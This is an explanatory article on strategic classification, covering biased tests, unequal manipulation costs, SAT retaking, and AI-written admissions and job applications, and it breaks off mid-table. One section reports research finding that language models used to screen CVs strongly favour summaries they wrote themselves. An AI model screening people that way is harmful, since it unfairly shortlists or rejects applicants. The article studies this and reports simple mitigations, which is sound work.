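# Biased tests and unequal manipulation: how they harm disadvantaged candidates and what can correct it

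## Skill, scores and manipulation: the basic model

Colleges, employers and lenders often choose among people using scores, such as exam results, ratings of job applications or credit scores. The score stands in for a quality that the decision-maker (the college, employer or lender that sets the rule) wants but cannot observe directly, like readiness for a degree or the likelihood of repaying a loan. The general word for this quality is skill.

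People who know that a score will decide their case try to raise it, and some can do so more easily than others. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when candidates know the rule and change their features to be accepted, which takes effort or money. The field belongs mostly to computer science and took its present form in the mid-2010s, though economists had studied related questions for decades under the names signalling and screening. In most early models, all candidates had the same power to raise a score. Researchers later dropped that assumption and studied the effects on candidates with less money, time or know-how.

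The basic model has one pool of college applicants and one test scored from 0 to 100. Each applicant has a level of skill, which the college never sees. Each also has an honest score, or score before manipulation, which is what they would get by simply sitting the test. The college sees a third quantity, the score the applicant submits. Manipulation, or gaming, means raising the submitted score without raising skill, for instance by learning tricks for eliminating wrong answers or by resitting the exam until one has a good day. It need not involve cheating. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use "gaming" for methods that break no rule but still give an unintended advantage.

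### Biased tests and unequal costs

A score can mislead even if no one has manipulated it. A test is biased when candidates of equal skill get different scores because their resources or circumstances differ. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more of them, but so do careful applicants who grew up speaking another language. An employer who treats every error as carelessness underrates these careful applicants.

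Unequal manipulation cost comes in afterwards, between the honest score and the submitted one. The manipulation cost is the money, time or trouble a candidate must spend to raise the score by a given amount. Two applicants can have the same honest score while a further ten points costs one of them a few free weekends and the other a month's wages. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, write this as a condition on two groups, A (advantaged) and B (disadvantaged). For every honest score $x$ and every higher score $y$,

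$$c_A(y) - c_A(x) \le c_B(y) - c_B(x),$$

where the left side is what the rise from $x$ to $y$ costs a member of A and the right side what it costs a member of B. The same rise never costs B less. The price of a course is only part of this, since the same fee weighs more on a family with little to spare, and Hu and colleagues show that differences of that kind fit into the same inequality.

Differences in wealth often contribute to both problems. A student who works evenings has less time to study for the test and less money to spend on coaching. But either problem can occur alone. The test in the grammar example would still be biased even if proofreaders charged everyone the same. Milli and colleagues give an example of unequal manipulation alone, in which a social media company identifies "influencers" by follower counts. Wealthy users can buy followers while everyone else has to attract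 them, so two people with equal followings today have unequal means of gaining more.

Credit scores may show both test bias and unequal manipulation. In a sample of 301,536 US scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They infer from the wage gap between the groups that Black borrowers plausibly find it harder to raise their scores by paying down debt, but they did not measure this directly.

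Test bias and unequal manipulation are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Biased questions remain biased even when coaching is free, and recalibrating a test does not change the price of coaching.

### The announce-then-respond game

The standard model is a game with a fixed order. The college first announces a rule, usually a cutoff, which is the lowest score it will accept. Each applicant sees the rule, works out what it would take to meet it, and decides whether to do so. The college then applies the rule to the scores it receives. Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses the game in that form.

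Let acceptance be worth 1 to an applicant, and measure costs in the same unit. An applicant who raises their score from $x$ to $y$ and is accepted gains 1 minus the cost of the move. An applicant whose honest score already meets the cutoff therefore has no reason to manipulate. One who falls short raises their score to the cutoff if the cost is at most 1 (assuming that applicants who would just break even choose to manipulate), and otherwise submits the honest score. Nobody raises their score further than the cutoff requires, so everyone who manipulates ends up exactly at the cutoff.

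Setting the value of acceptance to 1 only fixes the unit. Hardt and colleagues score rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, which makes acceptance worth 2, but the difference is not substantive. If members of one group gain less from acceptance, this appears in the model as a higher cost.

The college moves first partly because it has to say what it wants before anyone can apply. It could try to keep its selection rule secret, and lenders have defended such secrecy in credit scoring. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secret rules leak, that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its outcomes, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Moving first also lets the college choose its rule based on how it expects candidates to respond. This requires commitment, the ability to keep to the announced rule after seeing their responses. Game theorists call a game with this order a Stackelberg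 game.

A college that doesn't work backwards, and instead tunes its rule to data from people who had no reason to manipulate, will misjudge applicants. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a finding that the number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with success at school. An admissions office could use that number as long as nobody knew about it. Once parents know, they can buy books that nobody reads. This doesn't help the child, and the old correlation no longer holds among the new applicants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

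The same thing happens with a test score. Suppose the test is unbiased, the college wants to admit everyone with an honest score of 60 or more, and each extra point costs every applicant 0.1, so ten extra points cost 1. If the college announces a cutoff of 60, everyone with an honest score between 50 and 60 will raise their scores to 60, and the college will admit all of them by mistake.

### When everyone faces the same costs

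The college in this example can easily solve this problem by announcing a cutoff of 70. For an applicant with an honest score of 60, the ten extra points cost 1, exactly what a place is worth. An applicant with an honest 59 would have to spend 1.1 to get a place worth 1, and so does not try. The college admits exactly the students it wanted, provided that the scale has enough room above the cutoff. However, a qualified student with an honest 60 spends the whole value of the place on getting it.

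Hardt and colleagues proved a far more general version of this. Their decision-maker does not know in advance which candidates are qualified, but knows the cost function and has a sample of past cases labelled with the right answers. The theorem covers separable costs, where the cost of a move is a number that depends only on the destination minus a number that depends only on the starting point, or zero if the result is negative. With such costs, candidates care only about the lowest-cost profile that the rule accepts, so any rule, however elaborate, has the same effect as a single cutoff on the cost scale. The algorithm tries the possible cutoffs on the sample, accounts for how far candidates would move in response to each, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. With enough examples, its accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best that any announced rule could achieve.

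Even the best announced rule need not be perfect. It is perfect when candidates have a single score and the scale leaves room to raise the cutoff, as in the example, and the decision-maker then loses almost nothing to manipulation. When candidates have several features, a cutoff on the cost scale can only sort them by what is hard to fake, which may not match what the college values.

The assumption of separable costs has drawn criticism too. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls it unrealistic because it implies that, for any two profiles, moving from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. This is harmless for a single score, since anyone can do worse on a test at no cost, but odd for whole applications, since a student can't get a higher exam score at no cost by giving up the school orchestra. Without some such restriction, however, the problem becomes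 much harder. Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs, no efficient algorithm can reliably get very close to the optimum unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems computer scientists believe to be intractable is actually easy.

They also tested their method on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was inaccurate. This is encouraging evidence that the method is robust, but the data covered spammers rather than applicants and did not distinguish advantaged from disadvantaged groups.

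Hu and colleagues state that the result fails when manipulation costs differ between groups, even if the decision-maker knows each group's costs, those costs are close to separable, and the same honest score means the same thing in both groups. It fails because the decision-maker must announce one rule for everybody. If a point costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, a submitted score of 70 can come from an A applicant with an honest 60 or a B applicant with an honest 65, and no single cutoff corrects for both.

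An example with four applicants shows how the two problems add up. All four have the same skill of 62, as an unbiased test would measure it, and the college has announced the cutoff of 70 that worked well earlier.

| Disadvantage | Skill | Honest score | Cost per point | Highest score worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 62 | 0.1 | 72 |
| Biased test | 62 | 56 | 0.1 | 66 |
| Higher manipulation cost | 62 | 62 | 0.2 | 67 |
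| Both | 62 | 56 | 0.2 | 61 |

The college wants all four and gets the first.

### Errors and acceptance rates

A false acceptance is the acceptance of an unqualified candidate, and a false rejection is the rejection of a qualified one. Skill determines whether a candidate is qualified, regardless of the score they submit. The last three applicants in the table are false rejections. The decision-maker may consider one error worse than the other. For example, a lender may worry far more about a default than about losing a customer. Hu and colleagues therefore give each error its own penalty, and their decision-maker picks the rule that minimises the total penalty across both groups.

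Disparate impact means a markedly lower acceptance rate for one group under a rule that does not mention groups. It is also the name of a legal doctrine about such rules. A common yardstick is the four-fifths rule in the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If a college admits 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, the ratio of the two rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and the college would have to admit 40 from B to reach 0.8. The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if the numbers are very small. A proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw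 Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The ratio does not depend on who is qualified. A college that picked 50 candidates from A and 40 from B at random would meet the four-fifths mark, however many errors it made in either group.

### Where the models part ways

In the model described so far, every candidate gets an honest score without effort, and any effort to raise it makes scores harder to interpret. *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents* (Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues, 2023) instead models a student's score as skill multiplied by effort, so even the most gifted student scores zero without effort. Disadvantaged students have a smaller effort budget, which is the most effort they can spend on the test, whatever the reward. A student with skill 0.8 and a budget of 0.5 can score at most 0.4, while one with skill 0.5 and a budget of 1 can score 0.5. Unequal budgets therefore produce both the test's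 bias and the unequal power to raise a score.

This changes what a college should want. If nobody could prepare, a college would see unmanipulated scores in Hu and colleagues' model, but only zeros in Beyhaghi and colleagues' model.

Real preparation is probably a mixture of manipulation and learning that can add to skill. Hu and colleagues concede that courses for the SAT, the US college admissions test, teach some of the content, but they assume in their model that none of it helps a student in college. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a separate strand of work that treats candidates' responses as real changes in behaviour. Telling improvement from gaming is hard in practice. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) cites a result that designing rules to reward only improvement amounts to working out what causes what in that setting.

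The models also differ in whether the decision-maker can see who is disadvantaged. Hu and colleagues assume two known groups and one common rule because, they say, decision-makers can rarely set separate rules for groups, least of all for groups that the law protects. Without that barrier, their college could use two cutoffs. The college in Beyhaghi and colleagues' model could not, because it knows how effort budgets vary across the population but not the budget of any particular student. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) likewise treats the ability to manipulate as an individual trait. It proves that, under any screening rule the model allows, the better manipulator of two applicants of the same quality is at least as likely to be selected.

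## What money and time buy on real tests and applications

The basic model assumes that raising a score is at least as hard for disadvantaged candidates as for everyone else. Researchers can rarely observe this difficulty. They have to infer why rich applicants score higher than poor ones from the scores and, sometimes, from what candidates did to raise them. The test may be biased, rich applicants may manipulate more, or they may be better prepared. Bias and manipulation make scores misleading, but a gap in preparation does not, however unfair its causes, because preparation is what colleges want to measure.

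### The income gap in test scores

The raw gap in test scores between rich and poor students in the United States is large. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman matched the scores of more than 5 million students who took the SAT or its rival, the ACT, in 2011, 2013 and 2015 with their parents' tax records. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, more than 30% of students from the wealthiest families scored at least 1300 out of 1600 on the SAT or 29 out of 36 on the ACT, compared with less than 5% of students from middle-income families. In the Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023), Deming says that about 2.5% of test-takers from the poorest fifth of families reach 1300, compared with about 17% from the richest fifth. Only about a quarter of children in the poorest fifth take either test.

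Much of the gap exists before any test preparation begins. In a chapter on income and achievement, Reardon cites work by Duncan and Magnuson showing that children entering kindergarten from the bottom fifth by socioeconomic status score more than one standard deviation below those from the top fifth in maths and reading. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of that size puts the average child from the bottom fifth behind about 84% of children from the top fifth. Kindergarten tests could be biased too, for instance if they use words that educated parents use at home, but SAT coaching can't explain a gap at that age.

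Deming attributes the later gap to opportunities that accumulate over 18 years, mostly outside school, such as intensive summer courses and travel sports teams. These cost money, but children learn from them. In the model, they raise skill, so even a perfect test would measure the difference.

### Retaking

Retaking a test is the best-measured way to use money and time to raise a score. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) found in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* that 54% of nearly 14 million SAT-takers from the high school classes of 2006 to 2014 took the test more than once. Students with family incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students, and Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 percentage points less likely than white students.

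Retaking the SAT carries little risk for most applicants. Nearly three-quarters of the four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only an applicant's highest score. Most of these colleges combine the best result on each section, even from different test dates, into a "superscore." A bad day doesn't lower the score these colleges consider, so each retake gives an applicant another chance to score higher by luck.

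Comparing retakers with everyone else would exaggerate the benefits of retaking, since retakers may be more motivated or better informed. Goodman and colleagues avoided this problem by using students' dislike of falling just short of a round number. Someone who scores 1490 is slightly more likely to try again than someone who scores 1500, but the two are otherwise alike, so later differences between such groups can only come from the extra retaking. Total scores rose by an average of 46 points on the second attempt, on the 2400-point scale then in use, which the researchers attributed to learning or familiarity with the test. The superscore, which combines a student's best section scores, rose by 88 points after two sittings, so almost half of the benefit came from the way colleges combine results.

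Low-income students gained somewhat more from retaking the SAT than high-income students did, but they retook it less often, and the fee only partly explains why. A sitting cost roughly $40 to $60, but poor students could get waivers for two sittings, so the second attempt could be cheaper for them. Students who used waivers did retake more often, although they may also have been the best-informed poor students. The best single predictor of retaking was the date of the first attempt. More than 40% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took the SAT in their final year of school, when few test dates remain, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian students. The model's cost condition can hold here only if "cost" includes not having been told in time.

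Retaking raised the probability of enrolling at a four-year college by 13 percentage points on average and by about 30 points for low-income students. Goodman and colleagues calculate that equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the income gap in four-year enrolment among high school graduates. They warn that students who retake after narrowly missing a round number may be unusually keen on college, which would make these estimates upper bounds. Retaking did not change enrolment at the colleges with the highest graduation rates.

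### Whether equal scores mean equal preparation

If rich students could greatly inflate their scores without becoming better prepared, a poor student would be better prepared than a rich student with the same score, and should earn better grades in college. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, using data on 14,620 students who started at several Ivy-Plus colleges between 2017 and 2023. The Ivy-Plus colleges are the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford.

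If the SAT were biased against disadvantaged students, they would be expected to earn higher college grades than other students with the same score, but they did not. Among students who scored 1400, those from less advantaged high schools had first-year grade averages 0.03 lower, on a 4-point scale, than those from advantaged schools, a difference that could easily be chance. Black, Hispanic and Native American students had averages 0.11 lower than other students with the same score, which is statistically significant but the opposite of what bias against them would produce. Comparing students by family income, or by whether their parents had gone to college, also showed no sign of bias against the less advantaged.

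This puts a rough limit on how large the inflation could have been. In these data, an SAT score 100 points higher was associated with a grade average about 0.1 higher. If the scores of students from advantaged schools had contained 100 points of pure inflation, students from other schools with equal scores should have earned grade averages about 0.1 higher than theirs. The estimated difference was −0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, which rules that out. Inflation of 30 points would produce a difference of only 0.03, at the edge of what the study could detect.

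The arithmetic has weaknesses, though. The estimate already adjusts for family income, race and high school grades, which may absorb some of the effect of inflation. Because tests are noisy, a high score from a member of a lower-scoring group is also more likely to be partly luck. That group will therefore tend to underperform slightly at equal scores, which could hide some inflation in the other group's scores. College grades may also share the test's bias, since a student who has to work evenings has less time to study at university as well.

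The sample is also limited to students whom these colleges admitted and who then enrolled. Friedman and colleagues argue that this would not distort their test for bias if selection worked the same way for every group. That may not be true if admissions officers make allowances for an applicant's background. Finally, even if students from different groups with equal scores earn equal grades, equally skilled students from those groups may not get equal scores. The two kinds of equality cannot both hold exactly if the test is noisy and one group has a lower average.

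Test scores were informative at these colleges. Students with a perfect score had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher than students who scored 1200 on the SAT, while the difference between a perfect high school average and a 3.2 predicted a gap of less than 0.1. Elsewhere, high school grades can be the better predictor. In *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald that grades predicted college graduation more strongly and consistently than ACT scores in her 2020 study of a general population of high school students. Friedman and colleagues find that, across the literature, test scores tend to predict better in more selective settings, perhaps because so many applicants there have nearly perfect grades. The best evidence that scores are not inflated therefore comes from the most selective colleges,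 but retaking changed enrolment mainly at less selective ones.

### Essays and activities

The rest of the application depends on money at least as much as the test does. *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (Alvero et al., 2021) analysed 240,000 essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California in November 2016. It used software to measure the essays' topics and vocabulary, and found that these correlated more strongly with household income than SAT scores did. This correlation alone is not evidence of bias or manipulation, because rich and poor applicants have different lives to write about, and some of the difference may be in writing skill.

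Families can also buy help with essays. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers et al., 2026) cites research showing that professional coaching and editing go mostly to the affluent. It adds that polish can backfire, because admissions readers grow suspicious of an essay much better than the rest of the application.

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society’s Leaders?*, measured how much such things matter for admission. Among applicants with comparable test scores, those from the richest 1% of families were 58% more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than those from the middle class. Preferences for the children of alumni explained 46% of this advantage and the recruitment of athletes 24%. Those are choices by the colleges, and an applicant can do little about having the right parents. The remaining 31% came from higher ratings for non-academic credentials,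 such as activities and leadership. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Schools seem to produce much of the difference in ratings. Among applicants with the same test scores, those from private high schools with high admission rates had much better non-academic ratings than those from public schools, but no better academic ratings. Chetty and colleagues found that, after they adjusted for the benefits of the college itself, applicants with high non-academic ratings were no more likely than others to reach the top 1% of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work at a prestigious firm. Test scores and academic ratings did predict these outcomes.

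A credential that money helps produce and that doesn't predict later success looks a lot like manipulation, though a college may value it for other reasons, such as wanting a good orchestra. Rich applicants' advantage depends on the college's admissions rules. At the selective public universities in the study, rich and poor applicants with equal scores had nearly the same chance of admission. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that test preparation may have raised rich students' scores, in which case comparisons at equal scores understate their overall advantage.

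Deming concludes that dropping the SAT would leave colleges with measures even more closely related to wealth and would take away a poor but talented student's one chance to stand out. When applied to test-optional policies, his argument is stronger for colleges that would replace the score with essays and activities than for those that would replace it with grades.

### AI-written applications

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made a polished essay nearly free. This should help applicants who could never afford an editor, and in some ways it has. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software classed as mainly AI-written, although the program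 forbade it. The figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most. For a careful applicant who grew up speaking another language, this corrects the kind of bias described in the job-application example.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites Noy and Zhang (2023) and Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026) as evidence that AI assistance most helps less able writers and lower-quality applicants. It also cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which older, non-generative writing assistance made CVs clearer and increased hiring. Clearer writing can reveal real skill, so not all such help is manipulation.

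AI may even make applicants sound as if they come from a more privileged background. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained software to guess applicants' backgrounds from their essays, then tested it on essays written by language models. Depending on the model, the software classed 74% to 90% of the AI essays as written by someone with college-educated parents, though only about half of the real applicants had such parents. It also attributed most of the AI essays to private-school students.

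Sounding privileged does not guarantee admission, however. Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for around 400 variables from the application file. After they also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty was 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user, who submitted more than two such essays. The admissions office did not use detection software, but in an experiment its staff could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The estimates could still reflect differences between applicants that the file does not record.

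The penalty for using AI in application essays may fall more heavily on the poor. Lee and colleagues examined 81,663 applications to a selective US university from 2020 to 2024, using application-fee waivers as a sign of low income. In the 2024 cycle, they estimated that AI had produced about 10% of the essay text from fee-waiver applicants and 8% from everyone else. About 40% of each group showed no detectable use, so the gap came from heavier use among those who used AI. Compared with similar applicants who had not used AI, applicants at the threshold for heavy use had lower odds of a favourable decision, by about 22% for those with fee waivers and about 11% for those without.

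The admission gap between the two groups grew from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points after ChatGPT arrived, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The groups had already begun to diverge in 2022, probably because of test-optional policies during the pandemic. Poorer applicants may also get less out of the same tool. Their AI-assisted essays had a less varied vocabulary, and earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that students of higher socioeconomic status wrote more sophisticated prompts and gained more from AI. This seems to conflict with the finding that weaker writers benefit most. Both could be true if AI fixes weak writers' grammar while better-off users are more skilled at making the result sound like their own.

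### What cover letters still tell employers

Tailored cover letters used to help employers identify capable workers, partly because those workers were more willing to put in the effort of tailoring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs with a written proposal and a price. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

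Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. In proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more effort went with less tailoring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks on the same platform fell by about half.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These widely quoted figures come from a model fitted to data from before language models. They estimate what would happen if proposals became completely uninformative and are not observed changes in hiring.

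The simulation sorts workers by ability, not wealth, so it does not show that disadvantaged workers lose, though some probably do. Visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, which leaves capable people with few other ways to prove themselves. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* describes a theoretical model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) in which employers give more weight to experience when applications become less informative, and so turn away inexperienced people who would have been good at the job.

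### When AI also reads the application

Employers increasingly use language models to screen applications, so an applicant's choice of AI writing tool can now affect their chances. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI tools were widespread, had several models rewrite only the opening summary of each, and asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one. Most models strongly favoured their own. With controls for writing quality, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

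Those percentages are differences between two selection rates. A model that picks its own version in 91% of pairs and the human version in 9% has a bias of 82%. A bias of 67% means it picks its own version in about 83% of pairs. The models were less consistent when choosing between their own text and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed no steady preference.

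In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's language model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. However, the model was given only the CV summaries, whereas an employer would normally also have the work history. Xu and colleagues also reduced the bias by 17% to 63% with simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore where a text came from.

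A newer experiment suggests that the choice of AI model to write a cover letter matters much less when the screener also sees the CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the screening models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model gained 0.45 points on average and those by the least favoured lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. For comparison, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones on their CVs alone.

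Small differences in score can still change who gets through. With the worst combination of tools, about two of every 25 well-suited candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of the model that wrote their letter. The two lowest-ranked letter-writing models were small ones that run on a laptop, which Pagan and colleagues use to represent applicants without a paid subscription. This may exaggerate the disadvantage of being poor, because many people without a subscription use the free version of a commercial chatbot. The newer model was not always better, since GPT-4o-mini outscored its successor, GPT-5-mini, on letters alone.

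### How large the manipulation gap is

SAT retakers eventually raised their superscores by about 100 points out of 2400, and low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to retake. Multiplying the two gives an average disadvantage of roughly 21 points, or 0.07 standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that coaching also gave every rich student 90 points and no poor student anything. That would add 0.3 standard deviations, and the total would still be less than half a standard deviation. The gap at kindergarten entry is already more than one standard deviation, so most of the income gap in test scores is probably a gap in academic preparation.

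The 21-point average is small, but it is unevenly spread among low-income students. It corresponds to about one in five forgoing a gain of roughly 100 points, which is easily enough to leave a student below a cutoff.

Essays and activities probably leave more room for manipulation, but the manipulation is harder to measure. The richest applicants have a 58% admission advantage, and non-academic ratings account for 31% of it, which amounts to a chance of admission about 18% higher at equal test scores. That figure reflects both real achievements and paid help with presentation, and there is no independent measure of leadership that could separate them. It is uncertain whether AI-written text favors richer or poorer applicants. AI improves the prose of weaker writers most, but poorer applicants who rely heavily on it seem to fare worse with human readers. Having the right AI tool also helps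 less when a screening model sees the whole CV.

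## Why one cutoff misjudges groups with unequal manipulation costs

The size of the manipulation gap between rich and poor applicants is uncertain, but theory is fairly clear about the mistakes any gap causes. A single cutoff can't correct for two different manipulation costs. Hu and colleagues worked out where a college should set the cutoff and which applicants it will then misjudge.

### The perfect cutoff for each group

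In Hu and colleagues' model, acceptance is worth 1, so no applicant incurs a cost above 1 to get it. Let $\tau_A$ be the honest score at which members of the advantaged group A start to be qualified, and $\tau_B$ the same for B. They assume that $\tau_B$ is no higher than $\tau_A$, so the test may understate B's skill relative to A's but not overstate it. The functions $c_A$ and $c_B$ give each group's cumulative cost of reaching a score, so raising a score from $x$ to $y$ costs a member of A $c_A(y) - c_A(x)$. By the cost condition, the same increase costs a member of B at least as much.

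If every applicant came from A, the college would want a cutoff that the weakest qualified applicant could only just afford to reach. That applicant starts at $\tau_A$ and can spend 1, so the cutoff is

$$\sigma_A = c_A^{-1}\big(c_A(\tau_A) + 1\big),$$

where $c_A^{-1}$ turns a running cost back into a score. Every qualified member of A can reach $\sigma_A$, and no unqualified member will pay to. If every applicant came from B, the perfect cutoff would be

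$$\sigma_B = c_B^{-1}\big(c_B(\tau_B) + 1\big).$$

This is never higher than $\sigma_A$, because the weakest qualified member of B may start from a lower honest score, and spending 1 raises their score by less than it would for a member of A.

A college with applicants from both groups should choose a cutoff from $\sigma_B$ to $\sigma_A$. Below $\sigma_B$, it accepts unqualified people from both groups, and raising the cutoff to $\sigma_B$ removes some of these mistakes without turning away anyone qualified. Above $\sigma_A$, it rejects qualified people from both groups, and lowering the cutoff to $\sigma_A$ lets some of them in without admitting anyone unqualified. Both changes are improvements however the college weighs the two kinds of error.

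Between the two, the cutoff is too low for A and too high for B. A member of A will reach a cutoff $\sigma$ from any honest score down to $\ell_A(\sigma) = c_A^{-1}(c_A(\sigma) - 1)$, which is the real bar for A. The real bar for B, $\ell_B(\sigma)$, has the same form. The college wrongly accepts members of A whose honest scores lie between $\ell_A(\sigma)$ and $\tau_A$, and wrongly rejects members of B whose honest scores lie between $\tau_B$ and $\ell_B(\sigma)$. It makes no other mistakes, so its total penalty is

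$$C_{FP}\, p_A \Pr\nolimits_A\big[\ell_A(\sigma) \le x < \tau_A\big] + C_{FN}\, p_B \Pr\nolimits_B\big[\tau_B \le x < \ell_B(\sigma)\big],$$

where $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are the penalties for a false acceptance and a false rejection, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the applicants.

This pattern holds for any distribution of honest scores and any penalties. A college that badly wants to avoid rejecting qualified members of B must accept more unqualified members of A to do so.

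### A worked example

In this invented example, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, the honest score equals skill, and anyone with a skill of at least 0.5 is qualified. Raising a score costs 4 per unit in group A and 10 per unit in group B. Nobody spends more than 1, so members of A can raise their scores by up to 1/4 = 0.25 and members of B by up to 1/10 = 0.10. The perfect cutoffs are therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60 for B.

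Suppose the college announces a cutoff of 0.70. Members of A get in if their skill is at least 0.45, and 55% of them meet that threshold. Members of B need at least 0.60, which only 40% have. The ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73, although the groups are equally skilled. The college has wrongly accepted 5% of A and wrongly rejected 10% of B.

Moving the cutoff within this range doesn't reduce the total error. At a cutoff of $\sigma$, the college wrongly accepts a share $0.5 - (\sigma - 0.25) = 0.75 - \sigma$ of A and wrongly rejects a share $(\sigma - 0.10) - 0.5 = \sigma - 0.60$ of B. These shares add up to 0.15 for every $\sigma$ in the range.

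| Cutoff | A accepted | B accepted | Ratio | A wrongly accepted | B wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65% | 50% | 0.77 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 55% | 40% | 0.73 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 0% | 15% |

If the groups are of equal size, the college misjudges 7.5% of all applicants at each of these cutoffs. It misjudges more outside this range. At a cutoff of 0.55, for example, it mistakenly admits 20% of A and 5% of B.

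A college that only counts its mistakes has no reason to prefer one row of the table to another, but the rows affect applicants very differently. At a cutoff of 0.60, all the mistakes are wrongful acceptances from A, and at 0.75, they are all wrongful rejections from B. No row meets the four-fifths mark. To meet it by moving the cutoff alone, the college would have to lower the cutoff to 0.50 and wrongly accept 25% of A and 10% of B.

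The tie between cutoffs is also fragile. If 60% of applicants belong to A, raising the cutoff prevents more mistakes in A than it causes in B, so the college prefers 0.75. It then rejects 30% of the qualified members of B and makes no other mistakes. A lender that fears defaults more than lost customers would choose 0.75 even with groups of equal size. (A minority can lose accuracy in either direction. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which the decision-maker judges the minority less accurately whether its costs are higher or lower.)

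### Why the shape of the costs matters

The tie arises because the cost per point is constant along the scale. Hu and colleagues also consider costs that vary along the scale, in a simple case where the groups are of equal size, honest scores are spread evenly, both errors count the same, and A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's. They show that the college chooses $\sigma_A$ if costs are convex, meaning that points cost more near the top of the scale than near the bottom, and $\sigma_B$ if costs are concave, meaning that points cost less near the top.

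Raising the cutoff raises the real bar for both groups, but at different rates. Each group's rate depends on the cost of an extra point at the cutoff divided by the cost of an extra point at its real bar. A's real bar is lower than B's. With convex costs, an extra point costs less at lower scores, so A's bar rises faster than B's and the distance between them shrinks as the cutoff goes up. That distance determines the number of mistakes, so the college sets the cutoff as high as it sensibly can. With concave costs, the distance grows as the cutoff goes up, so the college keeps the cutoff low.

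Changing only the cost functions in the worked example gives the following results.

| Running cost of score $x$ for A and B | Best cutoff | Mistakes at that cutoff |
|---|---|---|
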